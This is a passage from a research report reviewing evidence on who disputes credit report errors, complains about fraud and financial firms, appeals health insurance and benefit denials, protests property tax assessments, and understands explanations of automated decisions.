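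None of the studies in this section follows people from an adverse action notice to a dispute. Sandler starts from the flag, and the others start from a complaint or a fraud. To test the explanation directly, a researcher would have to match a lender's list of refused applicants with a credit bureau's records of who then ordered the free report and who disputed something in it.

### Why dispute counts mislead

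The number of disputes depends on both how many people have errors in their credit files and how many of them dispute those errors. Suppose 10% of group A have an error and half of them dispute it, while 25% of group B have an error and a quarter of them dispute it. Then 5% of group A and 6.25% of group B file disputes. Group B has the higher dispute rate, even though its members with errors are half as likely to dispute them. Unchallenged errors also remain in the files of 18.75% of group B, compared with 5% of group A.

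If e is the error rate and c the propensity to contest, the dispute rate is d = e × c, and the two groups compare as

d_B/d_A = (e_B/e_A) × (c_B/c_A) = 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25.

For car loans, the dispute rate in majority-Black areas is 3.5 times the rate in majority-white areas. Wronged borrowers in majority-Black areas are more likely to file a dispute than those in majority-white areas if errors are less than 3.5 times as common there, and less likely if errors are more common than that.

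Nobody can settle this from the flags, because they appear only when someone disputes an entry. Measuring errors requires getting people to check their files whether or not they suspect a problem. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for consumer protection with the CFPB, published such a study in 2012. Sandler reports that 26% of the participants found at least one potentially material error in their reports from the three bureaus, and that about 5% had errors whose correction would have moved them into a better score tier. There is reason to expect higher rates among people with money trouble, because their files contain more late payments and debts passed to collectors, and each of these entries can be wrong. Almost 5% of debts in collection are disputed, the highest rate for any type of entry.

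The formula also leaves out people who dispute accurate entries. If a share f of those with accurate files dispute anyway, the rate becomes d = e × c + (1 − e) × f. In the example, let f be 2% in group A and 8% in group B, where more people have bad marks they want removed. The dispute rates rise to 6.8% and 12.25%. Group B's rate is now nearly twice group A's, even though a person in group B with an error in their file is still half as likely to dispute it. Credit repair firms, which charge people to clean up their files, have an incentive to dispute accurate entries too.

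### Comparing victims with complainants

One way to separate the two factors is to see who complains in a group of people all known to have been wronged. Raval (2018), an economist at the FTC, did this in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* with nine cases that the authorities had brought against companies for deceiving consumers. For each case, he had the company's customer records, which list the victims, and the complaints about the company from Consumer Sentinel, a database that collects complaints from government agencies and the private Better Business Bureaus. He matched both lists to census data for people's postcodes.

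One of the companies, Ideal, bought the details of people who had applied for payday loans and charged them without providing any service. Majority-Black postcodes had 162% more victims per head than the national average but only 82% more complaints, so a victim there was about 30% less likely than the average victim to complain (1.82/2.62 = 0.69). Complaint counts alone don't show this, because they were above average in those postcodes. In another payday-loan case, Platinum, the victim rate there was 185% above average and the complaint rate 42% above, so victims were only half as likely to complain.

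Raval then estimated how complaint rates and victim rates vary with several features of an area at once. When a feature changes by Δ, the ratio of complaints to victims changes by a factor of exp((β_C − β_V)Δ), where β_C and β_V are the feature's coefficients for complaints and victims. The ratio is 61% lower in an area where all residents are Black than in an otherwise similar area where none are, and the same comparison for Hispanic residents gives a ratio 43% lower. Few places are at either extreme, but the model also implies that an area whose population is 60% Black has a ratio about 38% lower than an otherwise similar area where 10% are Black.

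Income also matters, but less. The ratio is 31% higher in an area with twice the median household income, so victims in an area with half the income are about 24% less likely to complain. Education had no clear effect. The ratio was an estimated 10% higher with 100% college graduates than with none, and the true effect could easily be zero. In the 2019 European data, by contrast, education predicted knowledge and use of data rights much better than money trouble did.

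The result for Black areas is fairly robust, with a drop of between 49% and 88% in eight of the nine cases, though only six estimates are statistically significant. These comparisons are between areas, so they can't prove that a poorer victim is less likely to complain than a richer neighbour. Raval also needed at least 150 complaints about each company, so the sample would leave out frauds that hit only people who never complain, and the real differences could be larger.

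If these victims complain less because they don't know where to complain, the gap should shrink when the loss is large enough to make them find out. Raval compared five frauds that cost victims roughly $30 to $110 each with three that cost them over $2,000 on average. For Black areas, the gap was larger in the expensive frauds, with a drop of 80% compared with 52% in the cheaper ones. Raval concludes that lack of information isn't the reason, and finds limited support for lower general trust in other people and institutions as an explanation. He doubts that distrust of government in particular explains the gap, since complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus show a similar pattern. For Hispanic areas, however, the drop was smaller in the expensive frauds (47% compared with 76%), so lack of information could well explain part of the gap there. The expensive frauds were also mostly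 fake business opportunities, unlike the cheaper ones, and their victims may differ in other ways.

If the main reason people don't complain is that they don't trust it to help, clearer notices about how to complain would do little to close the gap.

These numbers probably don't fully apply to credit files. Raval estimates that complaints from majority-Black areas need about twice the weight of those from a typical area to reflect the true number of victims. If the same were true of disputes over car loans, the 3.5-fold gap in the flags would mean that errors were about seven times as common in majority-Black areas, which is hard to believe. More likely, people's tendency to contest differs less between areas for credit files than for fraud, or many of the disputes concern correct entries. The notices could explain a smaller difference, since fraud victims get no letter telling them what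 to do next.

*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) uses millions of complaints from Consumer Sentinel and finds more complaints per resident in areas that were more heavily Black, more educated or richer. These raw counts can easily hide the fact that, in the enforcement cases, heavily Black areas made fewer complaints per victim.

### What people say they did

Surveys of individuals avoid the problem of comparing whole areas. In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, Anderson (2021) analysed three surveys the FTC commissioned in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of fraud incidents, and this share hardly changed over the twelve years. It is close to the 44% of Dutch respondents who complained to the organisation after an unexplained decision.

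In Anderson's surveys, more educated victims were more likely to complain. Latinos were less likely to, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups, taken together, were not statistically significant. These results seem to contradict Raval on both points, but the two measured different things. Most complaints went to the seller (30% of victims) or to a bank, card company or other payment service (12%). Less than 3% of victims complained to any government body. Adding the Better Business Bureaus brings the total to 4.8%, so a database like Consumer Sentinel would contain only about one in nine of the victims who complained to anyone.

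Education could therefore help people mainly with the first call to the seller or the bank, which Raval's data don't include. A racial gap in official complaints would also be hard to detect in the surveys, because so few respondents had made such a complaint. As in the European surveys, part of the education effect may come from how people describe what they did, but the two sets of evidence agree.

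The kind of complaint also varies with income. The CFPB's *Consumer complaints throughout the credit life cycle, by demographic characteristics* (2021) counts the people who complained to the CFPB between 2018 and 2020 and matches their addresses to census tracts. People in poorer areas complained at higher rates about credit reports and loans they had fallen behind on. In richer areas, a larger share of complaints were about taking out a loan or the servicing of a loan that was being paid on time. Per resident, more than twice as many people complained about taking out a loan in areas with the highest share of white residents as in areas with the highest share of Black residents.

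A surge in mortgage complaints in 2020 came mostly from richer areas, where people apply for more mortgages. One might expect more complaints about taking out a loan to come from poorer areas, since this is the stage at which lenders refuse people. But the number of complaints depends on how many people apply, how many of them are refused, and how many of those refused complain. Without the first two figures for each area, nobody can tell whether refused applicants in richer areas are more likely to complain.

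The CFPB also found that people in middle-income areas tend to complain less than those in richer or poorer areas, possibly because poor households have more problems, while rich households have more financial products and more confidence in dealing with institutions. A straight line fitted to complaints against income would not show this pattern.

### Who gets money back

The CFPB forwards each complaint it receives to the company, which normally has 15 days to answer and must state whether it gave the customer any money, so the outcomes are recorded. *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (Haendler and Heimer, 2021) examines complaints filed between January 2014 and March 2020. Companies paid something in 5.06% of cases. The figure was 4.21% for complaints from the poorest fifth of areas and 6.26% for those from the richest fifth, a gap the paper estimates at roughly 30%. The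 gap between the areas with the most and the fewest Black residents was about the same size.

Poorer and richer areas filed about equal shares of the complaints in this study, so the gap in payments arose after people had noticed a problem, found the CFPB and filed a complaint.

Under the Obama administration, there was hardly any gap between richer and poorer areas. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, companies became about 30% less likely to pay complainants, and the drop was largest for complaints from poorer areas. The change started around the election, before the CFPB had a new director, so Haendler and Heimer argue that companies became less willing to pay because they expected a friendlier regulator. They suggest, without direct evidence, that companies kept accommodating richer customers because those customers bring in more revenue.

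The CFPB's April 2017 redesign of its complaint form might also explain the decline. The new form changed the options people could choose from, and companies may sort complaints by those options. The CFPB warns that the redesign makes it hard to compare complaints made before and after the change. But the decline began around November 2016, so the redesign probably explains part of it at most. The study also matched postcodes to county-level data on income and race, which is crude because many counties contain both rich and poor neighbourhoods.

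Haendler and Heimer (2021) concluded that less persuasive complaints do not explain why companies pay poorer people less often. Among the complaints they could read, those from poorer areas were about as well written as those from richer areas and mentioned refunds about as often. Haendler's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Banking and Consumer Finance*, which includes this joint work, still reports this conclusion, the 30% gap and the difference between administrations.

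*The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (Haendler and Heimer, 2025), the latest version of this research, uses confidential CFPB data on nearly two million complaints filed since 2014. Successful complaints brought in $1,470 on average. People with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask for a refund outright, allege fraud and attach supporting documents, and companies responded better to such complaints. Differences between companies explained little. Its abstract no longer includes the 30% figure or the contrast between administrations.

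The newer explanation deserves more weight. The 2021 study used a public database that contained the text of only 39% of complaints. Readability scores are also a poor measure of how persuasive a complaint is, because a clumsy letter with a bank statement attached can be much stronger than a fluent one without it. If the 2025 result is right, much of the gap arises when people have to provide evidence, which is the fifth of the six steps from decision to remedy. But if the gap really did open in November 2016, the companies' behaviour must matter too, because people in poorer areas did not suddenly become worse at attaching documents that month. Both explanations could be true if companies that don't fear their regulator pay only the customers who push hardest.

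The two versions of the paper report different results on who benefits when regulators act. The 2021 version examines complaints around two large settlements, with the student-loan company Navient and with the bank Wells Fargo. Richer and poorer areas benefited about equally, which suggested that an active Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) helps everyone. The 2025 version examines confidential reviews in which the CFPB checks companies' replies to complaints and reports the deficiencies it finds. These reviews led companies to pay more often, but people with higher incomes and more education gained disproportionately.

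Perhaps the two kinds of pressure work differently. After a big public settlement, a company knows it has wronged a whole class of customers and may pay them without asking each one for much proof. A reviewer who goes through individual replies can more easily spot a bad one when the customer has stated the problem clearly and attached the papers. If so, the reviews don't hurt people with weaker complaints, but reviewers are most likely to overlook their complaints. The economists seem to have had something like this in mind on the law firm Ballard Spahr's podcast, where, according to the firm's *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), they suggested picking out badly written but possibly valid complaints for extra review.

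Most people whom a lender has refused, however, need a corrected credit file, so money is the wrong measure of redress for them. In 2025, companies gave money in response to 0.02% of the credit-reporting complaints sent to them, and some other relief, such as a correction, in response to 40%. Haendler and Heimer's 30% gap covers only financial restitution, so the gap in corrections could be larger or smaller.

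A correction may also raise a person's credit score less than they hope. In Sandler's data, the average score of people disputing a car loan was 596 before the flag appeared and rose by about 6 points afterwards. The average disputer therefore stayed in the 580–619 band, which lenders call subprime. A tenth of all disputers gained more than 40 points, but another tenth lost 30 or more. Sandler measured these changes just after the flag appeared, when many of the disputes were still open, so the final effect could be larger.

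### Twenty times as many complaints

All of these studies use data from before the number of complaints rose sharply. The CFPB received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit and consumer reports accounted for 88% of the 2025 total. Because complaints about these reports almost never lead to a payment, companies now pay in less than 1% of all cases, compared with 5% in Haendler and Heimer's earlier data. Companies still pay in 12% of credit card complaints, so the overall drop doesn't mean that they have become less generous to credit card customers.

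The number of people complaining has also grown, but by less than these totals suggest, because one submission about a credit report can name up to four companies and people increasingly file more than once. The CFPB also blames credit repair firms and social media influencers who give credit advice, and says AI agents complicate matters further. These changes make complaint counts an even less reliable measure of who has been wronged. Georgia had the most complaints per head in 2025, followed by Florida, Mississippi, Alabama and Louisiana. In older data, that pattern might have suggested more errors in the South, but now it could also reflect where credit repair firms find their customers.

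Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and one nationwide credit bureau returned more than 90% of them. Many of these complaints may well have been fraudulent. But people who can't write a convincing complaint themselves are more likely to copy a template from the internet, and a company looking for mass-produced complaints could easily return theirs by mistake.

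So far the CFPB has handled the volume of complaints quickly. Of the complaints it sent to companies in 2025, it forwarded 97% within a day, and companies answered 99.6% on time, although 31% of student loan complaints got no timely response. These figures measure speed, and a fast reply can still be wrong. It is harder to judge whether the CFPB is pressing companies as hard as it used to. In 2025 it withdrew its circular on how thoroughly credit bureaus must investigate disputes. Protect Borrowers, an advocacy group critical of the current leadership, reports that the CFPB has also stopped publishing its quarterly figures on penalties and payments to victims, the last of which appeared in January 2025.

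In June 2026 the CFPB began to overhaul its complaint portal, citing abuse by credit repair firms and influencers (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). Filing a complaint now takes more steps (Gerstner, 2026, *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints*). Someone who files only once has to work out the longer form alone, while a credit repair firm can train its staff to complete it. The change might still help the one-time filer if it removes enough junk complaints that companies read the rest properly.

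The CFPB then decided to stop publishing the accounts people write in their complaints, arguing that they are one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, reported in August). Journalists had used these accounts to find patterns of bad conduct, including for several stories at the news organisation ProPublica (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*). The accounts are one-sided, but Haendler and Heimer also used them in 2021 to check whether complaints from poorer areas were worse written. Anyone who wants to repeat that check on newer complaints will now need the CFPB's permission to see the accounts.

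## Who appeals when insurers, tax offices and benefit agencies decide?

Dispute flags in American credit files are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the undisputed entries are wrong. Older appeal systems have better records. Health insurers count both the claims they refuse and the appeals against those refusals, and a property tax office has a value on file for every home, whether or not the owner protests. These systems differ in how many decisions they leave to software, which affects how much we can learn from them about AI.

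### Refusals by American health insurers

An American health plan can refuse to pay for care by denying a claim after the treatment or by denying prior authorisation, the advance approval that plans require for many expensive treatments. The patient or the doctor can then file an internal appeal, which the insurer decides. If that fails, some patients can file an external appeal with an independent reviewer.

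Almost nobody formally appeals a denied claim. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). In 2024, the insurers offering these plans denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19% of such claims. Patients appealed at least 263,000 of the denials, about 0.3%, and insurers upheld two-thirds of those, so formal appeals reversed about one denial in a thousand. At least 5,881 cases went to external appeal, roughly one for every 14,000 denials.

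Patients and doctors challenge refusals of prior authorisation much more often. The best records come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) puts the share of denials appealed at 11.5%, up from 7.5% in 2019. A patient who needs chemotherapy approved has more reason to appeal than one with a small bill for a blood test, and a doctor is waiting to start the treatment. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) adds figures for 2025 and also covers Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes:

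| Decision | Year | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims, in network | 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers | 2025 | 12% | not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers | 2025 | 14% | not published | 47% |
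| Marketplace prior authorisation, largest insurers | 2025 | 18% | not published | 43% |

The newer Medicare Advantage figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, and KFF weighted each insurer by its enrolment, so the difference between the two rows doesn't show that insurers became stricter in 2025.

Appeals succeed more often in Medicare Advantage than in the other two markets, possibly because an independent body reviews every denial that a plan upholds, without the patient having to ask. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this leads plans to consider the first appeal more carefully. If so, the independent review also helps patients whose cases never reach it.

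Appeal rates also depend heavily on the insurer. In 2024 they ranged from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, a gap that differences between patients are unlikely to explain fully. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated group of doctors, who may be less inclined to fight the insurer.

*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports a survey by insurance regulators in 16 states. Of 76 insurers selling individual plans, 52 said they used AI, or were interested in using it, to approve prior authorisation requests, but only nine said this about denials. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a health professional must review any Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity, and some states forbid insurers to let AI alone make such denials.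 Many prior authorisation denials are therefore not automated decisions in the strict sense, unless the reviewer merely confirms the AI's output.

Denied claims are probably a closer match for decisions that software makes alone. Only 5% of the reasons that marketplace insurers gave for denying in-network claims were about medical necessity. Another 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, which ordinary software can detect without anyone reading the file. State AI laws mostly concern medical judgments and don't necessarily cover these denials. Federal rules also restrict external appeals to medical necessity, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*. The denials that software can most easily make alone therefore have the weakest appeal rights. Patients appeal 0.3% of denied in-network claims of all kinds.

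### Are the unappealed denials wrong too?

In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and won more than 80% of the time. That success rate may not apply to the denials nobody appealed. If it did, about 74% of all denials would have been wrong and unchallenged.

People choose which denials to appeal. A doctor who knows that a request met the rules is more likely to spend an hour on the appeal than one who was unsure. The success rate among appealed denials therefore can't be applied to the rest. To find out how many of the rest are wrong, someone has to review denials whether or not anyone appealed them.

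For its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the HHS Office of Inspector General had coding experts and physicians review a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, and even 17% is far below 80%.

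Put together, the two sources give a rough propensity to contest. Let a be the share of denials appealed, s the share of appeals that succeed and w the share of denials that are wrong. If every successful appeal corrected a wrong denial, the share of wrong denials that someone appealed was

a × s / w = 0.075 × 0.80 / 0.13 ≈ 46%.

For denials that were right, the share appealed was 0.075 × 0.20 / 0.87, or 1.7%. On these assumptions, a wrong denial was 27 times as likely to be appealed as a right one. Nearly half of the people with a good case may have had their denial appealed, even though the overall appeal rate was only 7.5%.

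The 46% is close to an upper limit, because an insurer can reverse a denial that was right at the time. KFF notes that the doctor may have supplied documents on appeal that were missing from the original request. If half of the reversals were like this, only 23% of the wrong denials led to a successful appeal.

Many wrong denials are not reversed. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. At the 2019 error rate of 13%, about 530,000 of those denials would have been wrong. Appeals reversed roughly 380,000 denials of all kinds, so at least 150,000 wrong denials would have remained, and more if some reversals depended on new paperwork. The error rate may have changed since 2019, so this estimate gives only the order of magnitude.

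No comparable audit exists for the marketplace claims, where appeals are far rarer. The 34% success rate of those appeals can't show how many of the 85 million denials were mistakes.

### Poorer patients lose twice, but mostly at the first step

*Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) studied 1.5 million privately insured patients who had screenings, contraception or check-ups between 2017 and 2020. Insurers should normally pay for this care in full. They denied 2.11% of claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% from those earning $100,000 or more. After adjusting for region, insurer and type of service, the poorest group still had 43% higher odds of a denial. People with less schooling also had more denials, but that difference disappeared after adjustment.

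Horný, Hoagland and others then tracked 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019. UMass Amherst's summary, *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*, reports that patients with household incomes below $50,000, or their doctors, were less likely to contest a denial and less likely to win. Education made no difference to either outcome.

The income gap in reversals is small. Insurers reversed about 48% of denied claims from low-income households and 52% from those earning over $100,000, according to OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025). In the first study, the poorest patients were 2.07 times as likely as the richest to have a claim denied. Multiplying by the ratio of denials that stood (52% to 48%) makes them about 2.24 times as likely to be left with a denied claim.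 The two studies used different income bands and covered partly different services, so the exact figure means little. But equal reversal rates would remove only a small part of the gap between rich and poor, because most of it comes from the initial denials.

Insurers reverse about half of these denials, even though marketplace patients appeal only 0.3% of theirs. Many reversals need no formal appeal. For example, a clinic's billing office may correct a code and resubmit the claim. About two in five denials in the second study came from incorrect billing or processing errors, and KFF's count leaves out claims that insurers paid after a resubmission. The researchers couldn't see whether the patient or the clinic had contested a denial. Horný expected patients to be the main ones contesting denials but came to think that clinics often are, because clinics can collect more easily from one large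 insurer than from many patients.

This would also explain why schooling doesn't matter here, though it mattered a good deal for knowledge of data rights in Europe. If the billing office does the arguing, its quality matters more than the patient's degree, and poorer patients may go to clinics with fewer staff to spare. *Model act on insurer’s use of AI* (Carroll, 2025), a presentation for the American Medical Association, reports that only 20% of physicians always appeal, with lack of resources and low expectations among the reasons. The association campaigns on this issue, but it has no obvious motive to understate how often its members appeal.

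Surveys of patients find a larger income gap. Yaver (2024) surveyed 1,340 American adults and interviewed 110 patients, physicians and former insurance executives for *Rationing by Inconvenience*. Someone earning $25,000 was 9 percentage points less likely to appeal a denial than someone earning $100,000, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*. Only 36% of respondents had ever had a denial, so the estimate depends on what fewer than 500 people remembered.

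People remember appealing more often than they actually did, and the Eurobarometer had a similar problem. In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey, about half of the privately insured adults who reported a denial said that they or their family had appealed. Some of the gap between that figure and 0.3% arises because people remember a refused scan but forget dozens of small denied claims. But many of the reported appeals must have been phone calls rather than formal appeals. In an earlier KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal.

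The racial pattern in Horný's second study illustrates selection. Minority patients were less likely to contest a denial but more likely to succeed when they or their doctors did. The researchers suggest that some of them may have contested only denials that were plainly wrong. A regulator who looked only at success rates could conclude that the system favoured minority patients, even if more of their arguable cases had gone uncontested. Black and Hispanic patients also saved less on average than white patients.

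### Property tax

Most American homeowners pay a yearly tax on the estimated value of their home. Assessors can't inspect every house each year, so they use computer models that predict values from recent sales, size, age and location. An official is formally responsible, but for most homes nobody looks at the individual estimate. Software makes more of the decision here than in the other systems discussed.

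Property tax assessment models make systematic mistakes. Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, compared assessments with market prices across the United States. Within the same tax jurisdiction, Black and Hispanic residents had a 10–13% higher tax burden than white residents for the same public services. The Minneapolis Fed's *Yet another source of inequality* puts the average extra tax at $300 to $390 a year.

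Just over half of the gap arises between neighbourhoods. Buyers pay a lot less for a house in an area with fewer amenities, but assessments vary less with amenities than prices do. Assessments therefore tend to overvalue modest houses in unpopular areas and undervalue similar ones in popular areas, even if the model doesn't include anyone's race.

Appeals seem to widen the racial gap in property tax assessments, even though people with inflated assessments have the most reason to appeal. In the 2019 version of *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-Leon and Howard found that minority homeowners in Cook County, which includes Chicago, were less likely to appeal, were less likely to win, and got smaller reductions when they did win.

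An unjustified cut to one home's valuation can raise the neighbours' taxes, because many local governments decide how much to raise and then set the tax rate to match. For example, a town that needs $400,000 from 100 identical homes, each correctly valued at $200,000, would set the rate at 2% and charge each owner $4,000. If 20 owners appeal and get 10% off their valuations, the total value falls from $20 million to $19.6 million, and the town has to raise the rate to about 2.04%. Those 20 owners then pay $3,673 each, which is $327 less than before, while the other 80 pay $4,082 each, which is $82 more.

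If owners of a share a of the total value win a fractional reduction r in their assessments, and the town raises its tax rate to collect the same revenue, everybody else's bill rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ar). If the town keeps its rate fixed, the neighbours get poorer services instead. An appeal that corrects a real overvaluation also moves tax onto the neighbours, but they were paying too little before. The system is unfair when owners win reductions that the facts don't justify, and when owners of overvalued property never appeal.

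AI systems that allocate something limited could have the same effect. If a housing agency's software ranks applicants and some of them successfully contest their rank, others move down the list. By contrast, a lender that corrects a wrongly refused loan doesn't have to refuse somebody else.

*My Taxes Are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) combines a field experiment with a natural experiment. It finds that the expected savings and the hassle of filing, which it expresses as an amount of money, both affect whether households protest their taxes. An earlier version of the paper (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) also found a significant role for fairness and only a minor one for party politics. *Paying Your Fair Share* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner) reports another experiment, which changed what households believed about other people's tax rates. Households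 that came to think others paid a higher rate were less likely to appeal.

These are the most reliable findings on motives in any of the appeal systems, because the experiments don't have to compare people who differ in many other ways. But homeowners have advantages that most people facing an AI decision lack. They get a valuation every year, they know their own house, and they can look up what the one next door sold for. A job applicant rejected by software has nothing similar to check, so if hassle deters homeowners, it probably deters job applicants more.

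### Benefits, and a case where poorer people appeal more

Records of benefit appeals rarely include claimants' education, and comparing claimants by income reveals little when nearly all of them are poor. The clearest differences are between claimants with and without a representative. Hazel and Yvette Genn found in a 1989 study of British tribunals that a skilled representative raised a claimant's chance of winning a social security appeal from about 30% to 48%. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that judges awarded disability benefits to claimants with a representative nearly three times as often as to those without one.

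Selection probably inflates the American figure, because disability lawyers there usually get paid only if the client wins and so have good reason to turn down weak cases. The office controlled for many characteristics of the claimants, but case files don't include everything a lawyer notices at a first meeting.

In Britain, tribunals have in recent years found for the claimant in well over half of the appeals they heard about Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit. Fewer than one in ten of the original decisions reached a tribunal. Medicare Advantage appeals follow the same pattern, and the same caution applies here. Claimants must ask the department to reconsider before they can go to the tribunal, and many people with middling cases give up between the two stages.

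Officials or contracted assessors still judge disability in both countries, so these tribunals mostly review human decisions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, however, agencies automated the accusation itself, and the people affected had to disprove a calculation they often couldn't see. Disability claimants are usually better placed because they know their own condition and can bring a doctor's letter.

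Medicaid is the main exception to the pattern of poorer people appealing less. A federal review published in 2023 found that people appealed about 11% of the prior authorisation denials that Medicaid's private plans issued in 2019. The rate in Medicare Advantage that year was 7.5%, although its members are better off on average. Medicaid members are more likely than marketplace customers to know that they can appeal to a government agency or an independent expert (45% compared with 34%). In a 2023 survey reported by TechTarget, 46% of Medicaid members who challenged an unexpected bill got it reduced or cancelled, compared with 36% of people insured through an employer.

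These comparisons show that a low income doesn't necessarily stop people from appealing, and that a programme's design can matter more than income. They don't prove that Medicaid members are more willing to appeal. The programmes cover different treatments, and doctors file many of the appeals. Federal rules also limit what Medicaid patients can be charged, so a surprise bill is more likely to be a clear mistake. Inequality persists within Medicaid, where Yaver found that Black patients were significantly less likely to win their appeals.

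### Is paperwork the reason?

In their 2018 book *Administrative Burden*, the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan give the usual explanation for why people don't use the rights and benefits the law gives them. They distinguish three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a right exists and how to use it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and hours on the phone. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and a feeling of powerlessness. The same procedure is harder for people with less time, money or confidence.

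Lack of knowledge does deter some people from appealing. The Commonwealth Fund (2024) found that 54% of those who hadn't challenged an unexpected medical bill weren't sure they had the right to. In Yaver's survey, people who underestimated how often appeals succeed were less likely to file one. But lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason for the income gap. Education doesn't predict who contests denials in Horný's claims data, and Medicaid members, who are poorer, know more about external appeals than marketplace customers do.

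The evidence for compliance costs is stronger because of the property tax experiments, and a study of American disability benefits adds to it. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found in 2019 that when the Social Security Administration closed a local office, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding area fell by 16%. The drop was largest among people with little education and low earnings. The study concerns applications, but an appeal requires the same kind of effort.

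Psychological burdens are the hardest to measure. Yaver attributes many unappealed denials partly to them, and people in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups described feeling conned and caught in the middle. Many people who didn't appeal also thought it would make no difference. They may have been discouraged, or they may have correctly judged that their case was weak.

The theory must also account for how much a household could save. A household will usually appeal only if its chance of winning times the saving exceeds the cost of filing. Consider two owners who each have a 60% chance of getting 5% off their assessment, in a town with a 2% tax rate. The expected saving is $120 on a $200,000 home and $600 on a $1 million home. If filing costs each owner $150 worth of time and trouble, only the richer owner appeals. If the cost fell to $100, the poorer owner would appeal too.

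In health insurance, however, the amount at stake can't explain why low-income patients contest denials less often. The median unpaid amount on a denied preventive claim was $412 for low-income patients and $365 for high-income ones, and losing $412 is far harder on a household with an income of $30,000 than on a richer one. Poorer patients have more reason to contest but do so less, as one would expect if contesting is harder for them or for their clinics.

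The best remedy depends on whether patients or clinics do most of the contesting. Horný proposes an online form that patients can fill in at any hour, for people who can't spend a working day on hold. He also wants insurers to adopt uniform billing codes, which would help understaffed clinics get claims right the first time. If clinics do most of the contesting, the billing codes should help poorer patients more than the form would, and would help even those who never learn that an insurer turned them down.

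## Who understands the explanations?

A simpler appeal form helps only people who can tell from the refusal what went wrong. Many researchers have given lay people explanations of automated decisions, but they have measured different things. Some quizzed people on how the system works, some asked whether the decision seemed fair, and a few checked whether people noticed when the system was wrong. A rejected applicant can understand why a bank's software turned her down and still think the decision was unfair, and someone who finds an explanation clear may miss a mistake in it.

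### A degree helps, but a good interface helps more

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people in the United States to work out how an algorithm judged applications to a master's programme. They recruited the participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considered, such as test scores. Some of the other groups could browse fixed examples of applicants, while the rest could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed. Half of the participants outside the control group also saw a chart of how the attributes added up to the decision.

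Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes so people couldn't rely on common sense about what universities want.

| What people saw | Average score out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
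| Adjustable applicant | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable applicant and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

People with a bachelor's degree gave about 1.1 more correct answers than people without one, while the best interface added 2.9. People who considered themselves technically literate were more confident that they understood the algorithm, but they scored no better.

Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the interfaces worked better for graduates than for others, and their estimates are compatible with some interfaces narrowing the education gap. The regression appears to use people who saw the list or the plain fixed examples as its baseline, so the education gap of 1.1 answers is for the weakest explanations. With the interaction terms added, the gap falls to 0.6 answers for fixed examples with a chart and 0.2 for an adjustable applicant. With both the adjustable applicant and the chart, people without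 a degree are 0.3 answers ahead. The interaction terms have standard errors of about 0.7, so all of this narrowing could be chance. Finding out whether interactive explanations close the gap would take a much larger experiment.

### Numeracy and knowledge of AI

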